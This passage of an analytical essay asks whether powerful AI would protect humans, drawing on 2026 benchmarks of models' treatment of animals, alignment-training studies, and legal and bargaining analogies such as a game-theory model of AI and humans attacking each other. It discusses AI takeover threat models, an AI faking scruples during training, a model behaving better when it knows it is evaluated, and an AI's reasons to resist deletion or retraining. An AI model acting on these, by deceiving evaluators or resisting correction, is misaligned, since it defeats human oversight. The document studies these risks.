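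A model's exchange rates may not hold when conditions change. One of the researchers later reported that the rates move much closer to one when models reason before answering. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compares a model's choices among 50 outcomes, including human deaths and animal welfare, across five settings in which people might use it, and argues that the setting changes the model's preferences. If so, a single exchange rate is weak evidence of how a model would act in other settings.

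A model's stated concern for animals also depends on who asks and how hard they push. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0*, a test from Sentient Futures, a group that works on AI and animals, grades answers on 13 criteria, such as whether they acknowledge evidence that an animal can feel pain. GPT-4.1 scored 0.72 out of 1, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest of the leading models, at 0.65. The scores partly measure agreement with the test's designers. One answer lost marks for choosing to save a wild boar over a farmed pig because the boar mattered more to its ecosystem, a choice many conservationists would defend. Models that have seen the marking criteria can score nearly 100%, so the test measures whether models raise these points unprompted more than whether they are able to.

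Luong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Hold Their Values?*, tested whether models keep to their stated positions. They ran seven models through about 1,088 conversations each. A user might ask which bark collar to buy, then ask directly about the dog's welfare, and then press the model three times to change its position, for example by saying that most people don't agonize over such things. Scored from 0 to 1 on how well they kept to their positions, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.76 and Gemini Flash Lite 0.31. The averages were highest for pets (0.60), followed by wild animals (0.52), farmed animals (0.46) and invertebrates (0.40).

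This looks much like the human ranking, but much of the gap may come from the conversations, since people argue about shrimp in different situations than they do about dogs. When Luong and colleagues changed only the animal, the average difference was about 0.03. Another model did the scoring and gave higher scores than the human experts, who often disagreed with each other.

### What models do when sparing an animal has a price

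Two tests from 2026 examined models' actions rather than their statements. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models direct tractors in a simulated corn harvest. Whenever an animal blocked the way, the tractor stopped and the model chose between driving over it, which used no extra fuel, and going round it, which usually used two extra units. The tractors had more than enough fuel for the whole harvest, so the models gave up almost nothing by going round. The models avoided almost all the rocks, which would have damaged the tractors, so they evidently understood the controls.

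In one version, the instructions listed crops, teamwork and "morality" as what the model's team would be scored on, without defining morality. The other version left morality out. The table gives the share of encounters in which each model drove over the animal.

| Model | Instructions mention morality | Instructions leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
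| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The word "morality" largely determined what the other six models did but hardly affected the last two, which do not reason before answering. Going round the animal had no drawback about a fifth of the time, so a model with a rate of 100% killed animals even when it had nothing to lose by sparing them. In terms of the decision rule, it acted as though the animal's loss had no weight. DeepSeek drove on after considering whether it should avoid a pig and noting that the instructions mentioned no penalty.

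Claude Sonnet 5 came closest to weighing the harm to animals against the fuel needed to avoid them. With morality mentioned in the instructions, it drove over 17% of the animals when going around them used one unit of fuel and 39% when it used eight. But the effect of mentioning morality was fragile. Brazilek and colleagues found that four lines about how to drive the tractor, none of which mentioned animals, raised the share that Sonnet 5 killed from about 3% to 18%.

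The animals in the game were imaginary, and many kind people run over pedestrians in video games. No humans played this game for comparison. The instructions told the models to act as though the consequences were real, but several still described it as a game. The test is therefore poor evidence that a model would kill a real pig to save fuel, but it is good evidence that any concern a model has may not affect its choices unless something in its instructions calls for it.

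In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) had ten models book outings for customers who never mentioned animals. Choosing at random would have avoided animal exploitation 65% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 64.7% of the time and GPT-5.5 only 19%. The researchers had made the harmful outing the closest match to the customer's request, so the low scores partly reflect models following the request. When the instructions said the travel company cares about animals, the scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

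The models avoided a swim with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time but a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 kinds of outing, they tended to avoid those for which animal welfare made up a larger share of the public discussion (a rank correlation of 0.58). The total amount of animal welfare discussion predicted their choices less well. The sample is small, but the pattern is what one would expect if models learn which uses of animals people consider controversial instead of working out which ones hurt the animals.

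That would be fairly good news for humans, since nearly everything people write about killing people condemns it, while most of what they write about camel rides describes enjoying them. It would be less good for humans facing a new kind of harm that nobody had written much about, such as an AI warming the planet with its factories.

The two tests also differ from the surveys of what models say about farmed animals. In HarvestBench, every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals, and boars more often than pigs, even though models elsewhere give farm animals less consideration than wild ones. A farmer would probably protect his pigs as property, but might not think about them when eating dinner. The models seem to have picked up several human attitudes to pigs and to act on different ones in different situations.

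### What developers ask for and how far it carries over

Developers do not have to accept the attitudes in the data. In its constitution for Claude, which explains how it wants the model to behave and why, Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people it deals with and those its actions affect, and to weigh the interests of non-human beings that matter morally among many other considerations. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has since October 2026 followed five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and the models should serve what people value within limits that OpenAI sets. A model that did this perfectly would probably treat animals much as its users wanted.

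Both documents state aims, and the booking test shows that behaviour can fall far short of an aim. Anthropic wants Claude to take such interests into account, but Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the ten models tested, did no better than chance. For humans, the important question is whether training in good conduct still works in situations unlike those it covered.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026) that some training on human data does pass on human concern. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. So teaching a model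 the reasons for good conduct seems to work better than drilling it on examples.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh tried something similar with compassion for animals in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 3,000 invented documents that linked being a good AI assistant with empathy for animals. It then scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a version trained on compassionate answers to questions. The comparison was uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text. Training on documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. A control model trained on documents about urban density did not improve as much. If compassion is partly a single trait in these models, teaching an AI to care about animals might make it somewhat safer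 for people.

The effect on animals did not last. After 5,000 further training examples on unrelated subjects, the two versions scored 52.2% and 51.7%. A commercial model goes through far more training than that, but a large company could also use far more documents than Brazilek and Tidmarsh did.

Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in December 2026, was more pessimistic than Kutasov and his colleagues. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two views are compatible, since Kutasov and his colleagues described what the better methods achieved in experiments, while Lindsey described what commonly happens. Lindsey's view is more relevant to a forecast because developers can reward a model for treating people well only while people are in charge.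 They can't safely give it decisive power over humans to see what it does, so no training could fully reproduce that situation.

### The Shepherd Test

*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* would study an AI in charge of weaker agents, which could be simulated ones. Its Shepherd Test gives an AI four scores between 0 and 1. I is how far it uses weaker agents for its own goals, C is how far it controls them, K is how much care it gives them without getting anything in return, and P is how much priority it gives to preserving itself. The AI passes if I, C and P are all well above 0.5 and its care falls within limits,

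α < K < β

The written description also requires the AI to offer a moral justification for what it does, but the formula has no term for this.

An AI would pass the test if it used and controlled weaker agents while caring about them up to a point, much as a livestock farmer does, and would fail if it looked after them generously and never exploited them. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that an AI which passed would avoid domesticating humans. The test makes more sense as a way to detect a dangerous combination of power and partial concern, in which case people should hope that an AI fails it by caring too much.

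One suggested version puts a household robot in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet, and rewards it only for how well the household runs. Leaving the toy broken would reveal little about how it would treat people, since a toy robot has nothing to lose. Simulated people would make a better test, but an AI that recognised the simulation might behave well only while it lasted. In HarvestBench, the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 drove over was normally 19%, but 10% when it knew that the game was an evaluation. A bad result on such a test would therefore be more informative than a good one, because an AI has an obvious reason to hide bad intentions and little reason to fake them.

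### Whether safe motives must be humanlike

People might still be safe from models that cannot reliably acquire human concern, or that acquire the wrong kind. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, written shortly before he took a job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says the motives of advanced AI may well be strange, though he is less sure of this than Yudkowsky and Soares are. Early in training, a language model learns what honesty and harmlessness are, whereas early humans had no concept of genes, so natural selection could not have made them care about spreading their genes as such. He also observes that misbehaving models have mostly pursued goals that people recognise, such as finishing a task or avoiding shutdown.

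Carlsmith accepts that it would be disastrous to let a superintelligence remake the world according to values that were even slightly wrong. But he thinks developers should instead build an AI that follows instructions and refuses any option that would involve deceiving people or seizing power. These refusals concern the AI's own actions rather than the state of the world in the distant future, so they leave more room for error. He compares this to software that recognises cats in photographs, which can be reliable enough to use even though it makes some mistakes that no human would.

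The refusals he describes are constraints, like Nozick's rule against sacrificing people. The human version of such constraints would not be good enough, because the studies of pigs and humans found that people become less reluctant to do harm as they value the victim less. An AI that copied this pattern might be more willing to harm people than to harm its equals. Humans would be safer with an AI that was less humanlike in this respect and refused to seize power regardless of how much it valued them.

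Carlsmith admits that under this plan, an AI with long-term goals of its own might find a harmful action that its scruples didn't cover. It might also pretend to have scruples during training, and the stranger its motives were, the harder it would be to predict where any real scruples would fail. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that the plan could work, but he thinks it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange motives to stop an AI smarter than humans from taking power. If people have to rely on them in early systems, he wants them to move quickly to some safer arrangement.

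## Language, law and bargaining

An AI's scruples are hard to inspect. Laws and contracts restrain people from outside, so they can work even on people with bad motives. A bank that doesn't care about a customer still pays out her savings, because she could sue if it refused. Animals can't negotiate, own property, vote or sue. AI systems start out among courts, markets and elections that humans designed, and they deal with people who can object and negotiate. If these institutions restrained AI as they restrain the bank, humans might fare far better than animals do, even under an AI that cared about humans no more than people care about pigs.

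In the decision rule, an institution adds a term s for what the stronger party would lose through punishment or lost business if it harmed the weaker. It spares the weaker being when

w × L + v + s > g

A man willing to beat his dog may hold back because his neighbour would report him. The dog is then safe even though its owner doesn't care about it, but only because the neighbour does. A bank customer's protection, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone caring about her. Humans would need that kind of protection from an AI that didn't care about them.

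### Ants, honeyguides and bees

People who suggest that a powerful AI would trade with humans often hear that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), co-founder of the research group AI Impacts, examines this reply in *We don't trade with ants*. The reply assumes that ants have nothing worth buying, or nothing that humans couldn't simply take. Grace thinks ants could do a great deal for humans, such as cleaning the insides of pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, chasing other insects off crops and looking for leaks inside walls. They could also leave a kitchen before anyone poisoned them. Humans can get almost none of this by force, since killing a colony yields only its dirt and a few crumbs.

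She also estimates what the ants would charge. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day. Feeding them sugar would cost about $3 a day, which she raises to $5 to tempt them away from foraging. A colony of meat ants might strip a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, in three weeks, or about 70 grams a day. She guesses that people in a small cafeteria drop less than 70 grams of crumbs a day. The ants could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners charge about $35 an hour.

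Both sides would gain from this bargain, yet nobody makes it. Grace argues that this is because people can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Ants may also lack the memory to keep a promise made five minutes earlier. AI systems can talk to humans, so the communication obstacle would not arise. A superintelligence might have ideas that no human could follow, but trade requires very few ideas. For example, just being able to tell ants to move or be killed would save both sides some trouble.

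The greater honeyguide, a wild bird, is evidence for her explanation. In northern Mozambique, honeyguides lead people to bees' nests, where the people take the honey and the birds eat the wax. In *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016), Claire Spottiswoode and colleagues found that the honey hunters' traditional call raised the chance that a bird would guide them from about a third to two-thirds. Nobody has to cage or breed the birds. But the partnership has faded in parts of Africa where people now buy sugar, so being able to communicate makes trade possible but doesn't ensure that it continues.

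A reader of Grace's essay replied that people don't really trade with bees either, though bees are useful. Beekeepers breed them, sometimes by artificial insemination, truck them from farm to farm, subdue them with smoke, and replace their honey with cheap syrup. Another reader considered this an exploitative trade, but still a trade, because a colony can swarm and leave. Beekeepers work hard to prevent swarming, though, and some clip the queen's wings. Monkeys at a temple in Bali get better terms because they steal belongings that tourists want back, then return them for snacks.

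Grace admits that humans may eventually be less useful to AI than talking ants would be to humans. She is right that the ant comparison obscures humans' inability to communicate with ants, but better communication wouldn't necessarily help the weaker side. Coercing a being can be more profitable if it understands threats. Slaveholders could talk to the people they enslaved, and this made it easier to give them orders.

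### Hanson's retirees

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thinks people worry too much about whether future robots will share their values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a 2009 blog post, he asked readers to imagine choosing a foreign country to retire in. They would look for low prices, some people they liked and little danger of robbery or murder, and would hardly study a survey of residents' values. Once robots were vastly more capable than people, he argued, humans would be like these retirees, with few skills to sell but property to live on. In a rich enough economy, a small income would buy a comfortable life.

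In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson argues that robots need very little in common with humans to live peacefully with them. He observes that people already use trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers, and that these require only predictable behaviour and a language one can translate. He wants robots to settle disputes among themselves under the same law they use with humans. In *Chalmers Reply #2*, he says robots might keep to this law because breaking their contracts with retired humans would weaken the practice of keeping contracts, on which their own society would depend.

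*Might law save us from uncaring AI* develops this reasoning by treating law as a promise by a large group to side with anyone who is being robbed. A would-be robber has to persuade most of the powerful to change sides at once, and any of them might report him. If he succeeds, he lives among others who have just learned how easy it is to rob a minority.

If 99 AI systems and humanity each owned 1% of everything, each system could become about 1% richer by joining the others in dividing humanity's share. But a system would lose on average if this made the others more than one percentage point more likely to take everything it owns later. This risk could deter the systems even if none of them cared about humans. The protection weakens as humans own more. If humans owned half of everything, each system could double its wealth by robbing them.

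This deterrent fails if one system, or a few acting together, can overpower all the rest, because nobody could punish them. It also fails if there is an obvious place to stop, because AI systems that agreed to rob only humans would have little reason to fear being next. *Might law save us* therefore recommends many kinds of robots and human-machine combinations, with friendships and trade among them, and no separate laws for humans. That would help, but the line between a body and a computer program would still be very obvious.

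Hanson wrote that wild animals don't obey laws and are hard to work with, so people say they care about them but do little for them. His remarks suggest that other beings that can't take part in a legal system may be treated the same way. A commenter objected that Americans have given wild animals more and more protection since Theodore Roosevelt's time. If the commenter is right, animals got that protection because people came to like them, which would not help humans facing an AI that doesn't like them.

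Humans could also lose their property without anyone breaking a contract. Another commenter imagined 100 trillion AI systems voting to remove oxygen from the air because it corrodes metal, or letting inflation destroy human savings. German savers lost nearly everything to inflation in 1923, even though their banks could repay every mark.

### A game between humans and AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein consider an earlier period, when a misaligned AI has a fair chance of defeating humans but could also lose. They model humans and AI as two players who can either attack each other or leave each other alone. Under present law, companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them at will, so a misaligned AI has little to lose by fighting. The table lists the payoffs, with the AI's first.

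| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI gets more by attacking whatever humans do. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if humans attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for humans, so both attack and get 1,000, though both would get 3,000 if neither attacked. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

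Humans could give AI the sort of protection that cruelty laws give animals, such as a right against needless deletion, while still making it work for them. In one version of the model, the AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get from a war, and humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. But this works only if there is enough to share. If attacking a party that does not fight back brings 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split can give the AI at least 1,000 and leave humans with more than 3,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt the promise, since every improvement in its treatment would leave humans with less. Salib and Goldstein cite factory farming as evidence that people do not reliably grant rights that require them to give something up.

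They propose that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them, as corporations can. An AI might invent a vaccine in return for computing time to spend on its own goals. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but they could not enforce a promise by humans and AI not to destroy each other, because one side would already have been destroyed by the time of a trial. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades both have more than the 5,000 that an attack would have brought. An AI with property would also have something for a court to take away if the AI broke the law.

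That total ignores impatience, as Salib and Goldstein acknowledge. Suppose each trade is worth a fraction d less than the one before. An endless series of trades is then worth

3 / d

which exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.0006. With one trade a day, the AI could discount the future by about 20% a year at most. It would also have to expect trade to continue. A daily chance of one in a thousand that humans will become useless would reduce the value of the series to about 3,000, and the AI would do better to attack. If both sides knew when the trading would end, each would want to attack just before the other did. The game must therefore have no known end, and even then mutual attack remains possible if each side expects it from the other.

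Humans therefore have to stay useful for a long time. Salib and Goldstein hope that comparative advantage will keep them useful. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she could bill $500 in that time, so she saves $200 by paying an accountant $300 to do it. An AI short of chips might likewise pay humans to maintain its servers, even if it could do the work better itself. Salib and Goldstein admit that an AI short of energy might instead seize the power stations and let humans starve. Comparative advantage means that humans can always offer something, but an AI may not pay them enough to live on. In 1950, for example, horses could still pull ploughs, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

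Salib and Goldstein also accept that rights would not restrain an AI strong enough to win easily. "We are dead either way," they write. They don't want rights to help a weaker AI become that strong, so they would not let AI systems copy or improve themselves without human oversight. *Against Coercion* (2026) suggests that even a superintelligence would stay loyal to such an arrangement because it would want protection from other superintelligences. This repeats the reasoning about 99 systems, which works only if several systems have comparable strength. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), which would balance AI rights against human safety through court procedures, is more open about the difficulty. The proposal's success depends on humans accepting the expense and AI accepting limits to its freedom.

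Trade seems to reduce violence among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded with each other for centuries have less religious conflict today. But neither community there could easily do without the other or escape punishment by the state.

### Animals in court

Animal law can serve as a control case because animals are subject to legal institutions in which they have no bargaining power. People write the laws, bring the cases and decide whether to obey the rulings. Animals' protection in court therefore comes almost entirely from human concern, and the farm exemptions in cruelty laws are what one would expect when that concern is partial.

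Happy, an Asian elephant born in the wild, lived at the Bronx Zoo in New York from 1977. In a 2005 experiment she used a mirror to find a mark on her head, which few animals can do. In 2018 the Nonhuman Rights Project, an advocacy group, petitioned for her release under habeas corpus, a procedure that requires a jailer to justify holding a prisoner. The group argued that she was an autonomous being with a right to liberty, and asked the court to send her to a sanctuary.

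New York's highest court ruled against Happy, an elephant, by five votes to two on 14 June 2022. Chief Judge Janet DiFiore accepted that elephants are intelligent and deserve compassion, but held that habeas corpus protects only human beings. She added that animals cannot bear legal duties, that a ruling for Happy would call into question pet ownership and the use of working animals, and that any change was a matter for the legislature. Judge Rowan Wilson, dissenting, pointed out that courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people when the law gave them hardly any rights.

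Moving one elephant would have required little from anyone except the zoo, but the majority worried about the cases that might follow for other animals. Hanson hopes that fear of unsettling the law will protect humans once they are weak, but here the same fear kept the law from protecting a weaker being.

Some animals have done better elsewhere.

| Case | Ruling | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Bulls in India, 2014 | The Supreme Court banned a bull-taming sport, jallikattu | The state of Tamil Nadu legalised it again in 2017, and the court accepted this in 2023 |
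| Cecilia, a chimpanzee in Argentina, 2016 | A judge granted habeas corpus | She moved to a sanctuary in Brazil |
| Kaavan, an elephant in Pakistan, 2020 | The Islamabad High Court ordered his release from a zoo | He moved to a sanctuary in Cambodia |
| Estrellita, a woolly monkey in Ecuador, 2022 | The Constitutional Court held that wild animals have rights | She had already died in a zoo in 2019 |
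| Five elephants in Colorado, 2025 | The state's Supreme Court refused habeas corpus, 6–0 | They stayed at their zoo |

Guardians can help too. After the American football player Michael Vick admitted in 2007 to his part in a dog-fighting ring, a federal court appointed a law professor as guardian for his dogs and made him pay about $928,000 for their care. Authorities had usually killed such dogs, but 47 of these went to rescue groups. The Swiss canton of Zurich went further and employed a lawyer for animals. In 2010, that lawyer lost a case on behalf of a pike that an angler had taken ten minutes to land. A few weeks later, 70.5% of Swiss voters rejected a plan to give every canton such a lawyer.

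Money gives little protection to an owner who cannot defend it. The hotel owner Leona Helmsley left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble, when she died in 2007, and a judge cut this to $2 million the next year. Trouble still lived very well, but only because humans kept honouring what was left of the trust. Hanson's retirees could at least argue their case, though the judges might all be AIs.

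The rulings for Cecilia and Kaavan required little sacrifice from anyone, and no farmer had to give up a herd. The Indian court's ruling required more because it banned a sport that hundreds of thousands of people in Tamil Nadu wanted back, and the protection lasted less than three years.

### The Cherokee and their treaties

Some weaker human groups could speak, trade and sign treaties, and still lost their land. In the eighteenth century the Cherokee, who lived in and around the southern Appalachians, sold large numbers of deerskins to British merchants and were valuable allies in wars between European powers. In the Treaty of Holston of 1791, the United States promised to "solemnly guarantee" the lands the Cherokee had not given up. Over the next thirty years deer became scarce, France sold Louisiana and Spain gave up Florida. The United States then had little need of the Cherokee as traders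 or allies, so v in the decision rule fell. Meanwhile g rose, because settlers wanted Cherokee land for cotton and prospectors found gold on it in the late 1820s.

The Cherokee made unusually good use of institutions. They adopted a written constitution in 1827 and founded a newspaper in their own script the next year. Many lived much as their white neighbours did, and the richer families held about 1,600 Black people in slavery. Georgia responded by extending its laws over Cherokee land and barring Cherokees from testifying against white people in court. In May 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, by only 102 votes to 97 in the House. The act let the president offer tribes land in the West in exchange for their land in the East.

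The Cherokee hired a former US attorney general and sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court held that they could not bring the case because their nation was not a foreign state. Georgia imprisoned a missionary for living on Cherokee land without a state licence, and he appealed. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to white citizens by lottery, and President Andrew Jackson did nothing to stop it. In December 1835 a small group of Cherokees with no authority from their government signed the Treaty of New Echota, which gave up all the nation's land in the East for $5 million and land west of the Mississippi. Principal Chief John Ross protested with a petition bearing more than 15,000 names, when the nation had about 16,500 members in the East. The Senate approved the treaty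 in 1836 with the minimum number of votes required.

In 1838 about 7,000 soldiers forced the Cherokee from their homes. Roughly 16,000 people went west, and the usual estimate is that 4,000 died in the camps or on the way. They had refused an offer much like Grace's simplest bargain with the ants, in which the ants go somewhere else and live. Such a bargain can be better for the weaker side than a fight and still leave it with far less than it had.

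The Cherokee had to rely on a missionary's appeal to get a ruling against Georgia's laws. They then had to rely on a president who wanted the Cherokee gone to enforce that ruling. A treaty bound the United States only as long as someone with the power to enforce it wanted to. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled in *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* that Congress could break treaties with Native nations on its own authority.

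Language and law still helped the Cherokee. They used both to win over missionaries and many northern voters, nearly defeat removal in Congress and delay it by some years. Their nation survives, with more than 450,000 citizens. In 2020 the Supreme Court held that Congress had never abolished the reservation of their neighbours, the Muscogee (Creek), and an Oklahoma court soon applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee. Animals cannot appeal to past promises as the Cherokee did. But this help came from people who felt bound by their country's promises, and an AI might feel no such obligation.

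Humans would start in a stronger position than the Cherokee, because they wrote the laws and hold the offices. White farmers in southern Africa are a closer match in this respect, though much of their land had been taken from Africans. When Zimbabwe became independent in 1980, its constitution protected their property for ten years, and the new government largely complied. From 2000, after President Robert Mugabe lost a referendum, his supporters seized most of the country's roughly 4,500 large commercial farms, and the government legalized the seizures. Harvests and exports collapsed. Hanson expects the fear of such damage to protect property, but Mugabe's government accepted the damage to stay in power.

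In South Africa, the white minority gave up political control in 1994. In 2017 white people made up about 8% of the population and still held 72% of the farmland owned by individuals. The constitution protected their property, and the government wanted their investment, taxes and skills. Institutions can outlast the power of the people who created them, at least while the new rulers need those people.

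### Losing power without a takeover

Humans may not always be needed. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their institutions even if no AI rebels. Governments depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and companies depend on them as workers and customers. Songs and political ideas spread only if people pass them on. Institutions therefore have a reason to treat people tolerably, apart from laws and elections. If AI took over most of these roles, that reason would weaken.

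Elections might not make up for the loss. Companies run largely by AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, and the new laws could then make human workers and voters matter less. This could happen without anyone wanting it, because each step might look sensible at the time. A company would replace its staff because its competitors had, and a government would automate its offices to save money.

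Oil states offer some evidence about what happens when rulers don't need their people's work. Equatorial Guinea became one of Africa's richest countries per person after companies found large offshore oil fields in the 1990s, but most of its people stayed poor while the president's family grew very rich. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it saved much of the money for its citizens. Strong institutions can survive a source of wealth that needs few workers. But Norway's government still relies on Norwegians to staff its ministries, courts and army, and AI could replace them too.

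Greenblatt, whose estimates of deaths after a takeover appeared earlier, doubts that this could happen if developers learn to make AI systems do what they intend at little extra expense. People could then ask their own AI systems to warn them and look after their interests. He worries more about a few humans using AI to seize power. His reply is strong against the idea that people would drift into disaster without noticing, but weaker if they notice and cannot agree on what to do, since a country that kept humans in charge might fall behind one that did not.

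Another reply is that societies already look after many people whose work they don't need, such as pensioners. But pensioners vote and have children who love them. Younger voters also have a selfish reason to protect pensions, because they expect to grow old. An AI would have no such reason to look after humans, because it would never expect to become one.

### When law adds to concern

Whether an institution adds anything to concern depends on who would still enforce its rules if the concern disappeared. A farmer with no feelings for cows will still call the police if his cow is stolen, but the law against theft protects her from everyone except him, and he may slaughter her the next day. If people stopped caring about elephants, nobody would go to court for one like Happy. Selfish people would still enforce the rules that protect a bank customer's savings, because they have money in banks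 too.

Humans would have the customers' kind of protection if many AI systems relied on the same courts and contracts as humans, and none could overpower the rest. They would also have it while they still controlled something AI needed, such as power stations or chip factories. A single AI that had taken over would have no one to fear, so s would be zero. It might still obey the law out of respect for it, but that respect, like any other motive, would have to come from its training.

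Humans could try to use their present strength to bargain for good treatment later. One of Grace's readers suggested helping AI while it is weak in return for a promise of a millionth of one per cent of the universe once it is strong. That share would be ample, but humans would have to know whether the promise was sincere. If they could read an AI's intentions that well, they could probably use the same skill to build one that was safe without a bargain.
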